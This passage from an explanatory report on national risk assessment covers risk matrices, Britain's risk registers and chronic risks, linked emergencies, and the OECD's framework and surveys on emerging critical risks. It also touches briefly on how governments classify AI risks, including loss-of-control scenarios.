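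However, analysts rarely know the annual figures. A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century. Over five years that comes to about 14%, a likelihood score of 4. But three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If pandemics arrive independently at a constant rate, a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per century. The five-year chance could then be anywhere from 3% to 35%, which covers scores of 3, 4 and 5. The historical record for pandemics is still good compared with that for most risks in these assessments. For many risks, especially attacks, the Lords committee thought likelihood estimates could be uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

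The rule that discounts highly unlikely variations then excludes the most extreme versions of even those hazards that make the list. The rule is sensible because without some cut-off a planner could always invent a worse event. But expected harm may be concentrated in the versions it excludes, as with the 1-in-10,000-year event above.

Slow-building risks fit the method worst, because they may not happen at a single moment. The British government now assesses non-malicious risks over five years and has moved slow-building ones to a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Published in July 2025, it covers 26 risks, including climate change and resistance to antimicrobial drugs. According to the document, traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for these risks because they are systemic and long-lasting. Analysts describe each risk's current state, explore possible futures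 in workshops and map its links with sudden emergencies.

Artificial intelligence is one of the 26 chronic risks. The document's worked example for businesses combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cyber-security staff. The 2026 register's guide also describes AI as making cyber-attacks faster, easier and possible for less skilled attackers. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the sudden events they score.

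In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), did not commit to including them. The minister pointed to the register's treatment of AI as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department, which contains loss-of-control scenarios. The new entries described in the 2026 guide cover digital failures, data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

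A likelihood score for something without precedent could be little more than a guess, which is a reason to keep loss of control in a separate register of chronic risks. But the chronic category is meant for gradual harm, and a loss of control could be sudden. Readers of the national register also can't compare loss of control with a pandemic or a blackout if it is listed elsewhere.

### Risks that set each other off

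If two emergencies each have a 5% chance of happening within five years and are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the first instead raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 2.5%, ten times as high. Each emergency's own score is the same in either case, so the matrix doesn't show the difference.

Infrastructure makes such links common. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, told the Lords committee about a study in which 40% of simulated electricity system failures caused failures in other infrastructure. Other work by his team found that 15% of the country's homes were at risk of flooding, while 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. A flood scenario that counts only flooded homes would miss most of the people affected.

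A government's response to one emergency can also cause another. The pre-COVID assessments did not examine the side effects of measures such as lockdowns. An official British board acknowledged in April 2022 that this was a significant gap, noting that lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Vallance had warned the secretariat in July 2019 that its method did not capture connections between risks well enough, and Hammond agreed that this needed exploring.

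Risks that occur together may be the hardest of these problems to fix. The 87 standalone risks in the 2026 register form 3,741 possible pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. Ian Lisk, another of the committee's witnesses, said that no country had solved the problem. A partial answer is to plan for shared consequences. Hospitals need backup power whether a storm, a cyber-attack or a solar flare has cut the supply, and the British government bases planning assumptions on consequences that many risks share. This covers a good deal, but officials still can't tell from it how likely hospitals are to lose power and staff in the same week.

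Hallett found little progress by 2024. The 2022 assessment did not appear to mention interconnected risks, and the government's December 2023 update showed no evidence of improvement. The 2025 mapping of chronic against acute risks was an improvement, but it does not produce joint probabilities.

### Ten assessors, five hazards

If estimates for rare events were reliable, separate assessors should give similar ratings to hazards that cross borders. The CSS comparison of five hazards comes closest to testing this, and the ratings differed notably. Including Swiss Re alongside the nine countries was useful because a reinsurer isn't protecting a ministry's budget.

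Two countries can report very different likelihoods without disagreeing about the hazard. Suppose one scores a 1-in-100-year solar storm over five years and the other scores a 1-in-1,000-year storm over one year. The first reports a likelihood of 4.9% and the second 0.1%, a 49-fold difference, and both are right. A pandemic rating from before 2020 may also differ from a later one only because assessors had learned more by then.

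The comparison is therefore fairly weak evidence that governments misjudge rare hazards, and better evidence that outsiders cannot tell misjudgement from differences in method. A better test would have all ten assessors rate the same storm over the same period and on the same scale. The European Union has been trying to bring national methods closer together since the late 2000s, and *National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021) examines that process in a study of comparability.

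### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices often concede that the scores are rough, but matrices and national assessments have uses that don't require a likelihood accurate to within a factor of five. The consultant Talbot (2018) values a matrix for keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2025) presents the national assessment as a tool for discussing risk, setting priorities and training emergency responders. Lidén argues that covering all hazards together helps officials in policing, disaster management and industrial safety to coordinate.

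*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though itself a critique, observes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. For a new kind of attack, replacing a score of 2 with a precise figure would not make the estimate better founded, and readers might trust the figure more.

This argument defends the meetings better than the ranking, because the Royal Academy of Engineering lists prioritisation and the allocation of resources among the purposes of the British assessment, and the order of the risks matters for both. Vallance warned the Lords against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its place on the matrix. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), from a British think tank on extreme risks, counted 89 risks in that edition, many of them previously confidential, up from 38 in 2020. Greater openness lets more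 people challenge the estimates, but it also leaves ministers with more risks to choose between.

The academy's most radical proposal was to plot impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. A catastrophe for which the country has no plan would then rank highest, however rare it was. That would correct the bias against rare events, but a minister would still need some idea of likelihood to decide how much attention a remote danger deserves. The academy still wanted likelihood to play a part in setting priorities, but not the main part, and suggested testing the proposal on a single risk first.

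UK ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords' report in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) reports that the academy's findings contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment and register. The 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact, with five classes for each.

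## What has the Forum proposed for emerging risks, and do governments act on their assessments?

The Forum has proposed a procedure for managing new and poorly understood risks. The OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* (2024), which supports the 2014 Recommendation, has seven steps, the last of which brings these risks into a country's ordinary risk management. An emerging critical risk must meet the 2014 definition of a critical risk, so likelihood is still part of the definition. It must also be either new, or familiar but changing under new or unfamiliar conditions. Electric vehicle fires, which Korea now includes in its national drills, are an example of the second kind, because firefighters know car fires well but have less experience with large batteries.

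### The seven steps

The steps below follow the summary in the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. The example, a long loss of satellite navigation signals, is invented.

1. **Identify the risk.** Officials look for early signs through horizon scanning, foresight exercises and outside experts. They notice that more ships are reporting false positions.
2. **Assess it and share the information.** Analysts work out what a long outage would do to ports, power grids and phone networks, and tell the organisations that run them.
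3. **Assess how well the country manages it.** Officials check which ministry is responsible, what legal powers it has and whether any backup exists.
4. **Develop recommendations and put them in order.** One might be a backup signal from ground stations, and another might be better clocks for phone masts.
5. **Hold exercises.** Ministries and companies rehearse a week without the signal, which tests both the suspected gaps and the proposed remedies.
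6. **Write flexible plans.** Officials revise these as the threat changes.
7. **Implement the recommendations.** Ministries put them into policies and budgets, make someone accountable and monitor the results.

A scored list of risks mostly covers the first two steps. The third step is close to the Royal Academy of Engineering's idea of judging a risk by how prepared the country is for it. Exercises are also useful where the matrix is weakest, because they can expose a missing legal power or an empty warehouse without anyone estimating a probability.

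Officials still need a way to rank their recommendations. Israel uses severity, likelihood and economic considerations, so it still faces the problem of estimating likelihood. Korea's interior ministry considers factors including urgency and readiness, but the OECD found that the Korean government had no formal system for setting priorities and still struggled with deeply uncertain risks.

### How to look for a risk that isn't on the list

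*Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, December 2024) proposes a method for identifying and describing global risks under the Framework. The method begins with horizon scanning for "weak signals" of change. Besides the usual reports, analysts can use patents, generative AI and crowd forecasting, which pools many people's predictions. Patents can show what companies are developing before anything is on sale.

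Participants then explore what the signals could lead to. In a futures wheel, they write a development in the middle of a page, put its direct consequences in a ring around it, and add the consequences of those in a further ring. Cross-impact analysis deals with several developments at once by asking how strongly each would make the others more likely or worse. Here is a simple version with invented scores, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a strong one:

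| If this happens... | Cloud failure | Payments outage | Food shortage | Public disorder | Total effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud failure | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Payments outage | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Food shortage | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Public disorder | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| **Total effect from others** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | |

The failure of a large cloud computing provider affects every other risk in the table and is affected by none of them. Food shortages and disorder mostly result from other problems. Polchar emphasises understanding risks "at source", which in this example would mean paying for a second cloud provider before hiring more police. The totals are only a rough guide. A cloud failure has a direct score of just 1 for disorder, but it would also cause disorder indirectly, through the payments outage and the food shortage.

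The table needs 12 judgements for four developments. It would need 7,482 for the 87 standalone risks in Britain's 2026 register, so the technique suits a small group of risks that analysts already suspect are linked.

The scores also depend on the society where the events happen. A payments outage would stop food sales sooner in a country where hardly anyone carries cash. Polchar's "Risk-Worlds" address this by placing risks in several possible futures and exploring how they would develop and interact in each.

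Polchar aims to widen the range of futures that officials consider rather than predict a single one. This makes the method hard to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with it. A government could at least review its scans from five or ten years earlier and count how many later crises and how many false alarms they included.

### Four governments against the Framework

The OECD used the Framework to examine Ireland, Israel, Korea and, in the United States, the Department of Homeland Security. Its analysts read documents, sent out an online questionnaire and interviewed officials. They then matched each country's practices to a maturity model, which describes how developed a government's practice can be at each of the seven steps.

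The model has five levels. A "nascent" government has taken a few initial actions, and a "progressing" one has put some of the measures for a step into practice. An "established" government has put all of them into practice as part of the country's wider risk management. A "leading" government does the best that is generally possible today and reviews its work with metrics, so one that does everything well but doesn't use metrics remains "established". A "pioneering" government is already working towards what new technology and closer cooperation with outsiders might allow in the medium term.

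Israel rated highest, at "leading" or above on most aspects of the Framework. Its emergency management authority combines different agencies' threat assessments into one document, which binds every ministry once the cabinet approves it. Ministries also have to plan for risks outside their explicit mandate. The country's digital agency looks for early signs in internet searches, aggregated purchases, and smartwatch data on sleep and anxiety. Israel still has difficulty backing recommendations with enough money and detailed plans.

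Korea set up a centre for identifying emerging risks after a crowd crush killed many people in Seoul's Itaewon district in 2022. A committee evaluates and classifies possible new hazards twice a year, and the results go into public reports and national safety plans. Every six months, the government writes to agencies about the recommendations they have received. Agencies don't have to comply, but the OECD found that the letters had guided some regulatory changes.

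Ireland is better at finding emerging risks than at preparing for them. The prime minister's department produces a national assessment of strategic risks every year, and the defence department produces one of emergencies every three years. The OECD found no regular exercises for emerging risks and no documented process, with performance indicators, for carrying out recommendations. Each risk has a lead department, but nobody at the centre of government has enough "reach" into the departments to audit their work.

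In the United States, agencies within the Department of Homeland Security use their own methods, and no single office in the department is responsible for a comprehensive risk assessment. Recommendations tend to go forward when senior leaders notice a risk, but the department has no robust way to decide which changes deserve their attention. One official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to accept new responsibilities "without corresponding resources". The OECD calls the American approach "decentralised but robust" in the foreword, which is hard to reconcile with its finding of "no unified, robust process" for identifying and assessing emerging risks across the system.

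These ratings depend on the accuracy of officials' accounts. Some findings, including Ireland's lack of regular exercises, are sourced to a single interview. Officials have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own systems, so the criticisms of Ireland and the United States are probably more reliable than the praise for Israel. The model also measures procedures, so a government could score well on all seven steps and still miss the next crisis. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* acknowledges in its concluding chapter that its lessons can be generalised only if researchers repeat the study in more countries. All four governments, however, had trouble connecting the risks they identified with policy and budgets.

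### What 27 governments reported

Two surveys conducted through the Forum cover many more countries. The 2016 survey, which covered 34 countries according to Marsh McLennan, is the baseline. The OECD concluded from its results, in a first progress report published in 2018, that countries were following the Recommendation unevenly, with strong implementation in three of the five areas and gaps in reducing disaster risk and learning from past crises.

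The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* updates this with surveys from 2022 to 2025. The OECD describes it as drawing on 34 countries, but most of the counts on critical risks come from a 2022 questionnaire and cover only 27 of the 41 Adherents. The report relies on answers from officials who also helped to design the survey.

According to the OECD, the number of Adherents that have developed a national risk assessment has increased "significantly" since 2016, and governments have updated most of these assessments at least once. The OECD's conclusions give no figure for the increase.

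Publication is harder to judge. In its executive summary, the OECD writes that publishing a national risk register was an exception in 2016 and is now a widely followed practice. Yet in its chapter on transparency, the OECD finds that only "a few" respondents publish a register describing risks by likelihood and consequences. Both could be true if many governments now publish some kind of overview and few publish the scores. The counts in the table come from the OECD's transparency chapter:

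| What respondents reported | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed risk policies after a disaster | 26 of 36 | 15 of 27 |
| Shared information on terrorist threats with infrastructure operators | 17 of 36 | 9 of 27 |
| Published the evidence behind their assessments in full | – | 8 of 27 |
| Evaluated how well preparedness measures work | – | 15 of 27 |
| Had a body to hold officials accountable for managing critical risks | – | 12 of 27 |

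The share of countries that conducted a review after a disaster fell from 72% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, but this is weak evidence that governments have become worse at learning from disasters. The two surveys had different respondents. If all 27 countries that answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and the nine that dropped out had all reported a review, the number of reviews among the 27 would have fallen only from 17 to 15. Countries without a disaster also have nothing to review. In 2022, 18 respondents reported a major crisis other than COVID-19, so 15 reviews may mean that most of the countries that needed one held it.

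The OECD also reports declines in work more directly related to emerging risks, including support for public research on specific emerging risks, and research and modelling on the links between risks. Its previous report had called for more attention to both. A smaller share of respondents use local risk assessments, and the most common tools for anticipating risks still focus on the best-known ones. The OECD describes the declines as slight, and the same doubts about who answered apply. The 2022 answers also predate the Framework, so they can't show whether it has helped.

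### Plans without the money

COVID-19 is the clearest example of how governments use their risk assessments. According to the OECD, all but one of the 27 respondents had assessed a human pandemic as a critical risk, and 24 had used the assessment to write a response plan before COVID-19. Most of these governments therefore did not ignore their assessments.

The plans had two weaknesses. First, most assumed that a pandemic would be influenza, as Britain's did. About a third of respondents told the OECD that their procedures for isolation, quarantine and vaccines had been less useful against COVID-19 than more general measures such as communication. Second, several of the capabilities that governments had developed were too small for a pandemic of that intensity. The OECD says the main difficulty is turning assessments into decisions that need large public investments, such as stockpiles, alternative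 suppliers and spare production capacity. It saw the same difficulty when Russia's war against Ukraine led to gas and fuel shortages.

In Latvia, for example, the State Audit Office found in 2022 that funding requests for the country's material reserves had gone unmet for four years. During the pandemic, the government had to buy protective equipment through the defence sector because the reserve system could not supply it.

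Korea did invest after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. It adopted 48 reforms, and by November 2020 it had about 600 screening and testing centres and enough laboratory capacity for 110,000 tests a day. The OECD links these reforms to Korea's success in slowing COVID-19 without the stay-at-home orders used in most other member countries. But Korea was responding to a recent outbreak, much as it created its risk centre after Itaewon. Its reforms are evidence that governments act after disasters, but they are little help in judging whether an assessment alone would have persuaded Korean ministers to spend the money.

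Governments have weak incentives to act on their assessments. A ministry pays for a stockpile now and may never use it, and few respondents analyse costs and benefits to show whether such spending is worthwhile. Officials who neglect a known risk are seldom penalised. Of the 12 countries with an accountability body, six told the OECD that the body could hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, and only one said it could fine an agency. These bodies most often investigate failures to prepare for or respond to emergencies, and rarely investigate failures to prevent them.

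### Artificial intelligence in the OECD's work

The OECD says governments need to better understand technological risks such as artificial intelligence, as well as supply chain disruption, emerging climate risks and hybrid threats (hostile acts that combine methods such as sabotage and disinformation). It wants governments to use that understanding to identify where they lack the authority to prevent or reduce harm.

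The OECD presents the work of a separate Expert Group on AI Futures as a good example of identifying emerging risks. The group began in July 2023 with a review of about 250 sources, which produced a list of 36 possible risks. Members rated each one for importance and "actionability", then used the ratings and later discussions to choose ten priorities, published in November 2024. These include more sophisticated cyber-attacks, races between developers who invest too little in safety as a result, the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and accidents in critical systems. Another is unexpected harm from "inadequate alignment of AI system objectives with human preferences and values", meaning that a system pursues something other than what people want.

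The group's ratings can't go straight onto a national risk matrix because they measure neither likelihood nor impact. Favouring risks that governments can act on makes sense for a policy agenda, but it could lower the ranking of a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to remedy. The OECD also cites Britain's Central AI Risk Function as an example of clear ownership of a risk. The unit was created in autumn 2023 and maintains the government's separate AI risk register.

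### The draft revision

The OECD has drafted a revised Recommendation and invited public comments on it from 13 January to 14 February 2026. In the published outline, the main change to risk assessment is its purpose. In 2014 the Council asked countries to use their assessments to set priorities. The new outline calls for a process that identifies and assesses critical risks and informs decisions on "closing gaps in capabilities and capacities" (OECD, 2026). This is close to the third step of the Framework, and it addresses the failure to invest that the OECD found after COVID-19. The outline also puts more emphasis on the supply of essential goods.

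Like the 2014 text, the revised Recommendation mentions no common scale, time horizon or list of hazards. The OECD would regularly review how countries implement it and report to its Council.

The Public Governance Committee must approve the final draft before the Council can adopt it. In late July 2026 the OECD was still describing what the draft would do "if adopted", so the 2014 Recommendation apparently remained in force.
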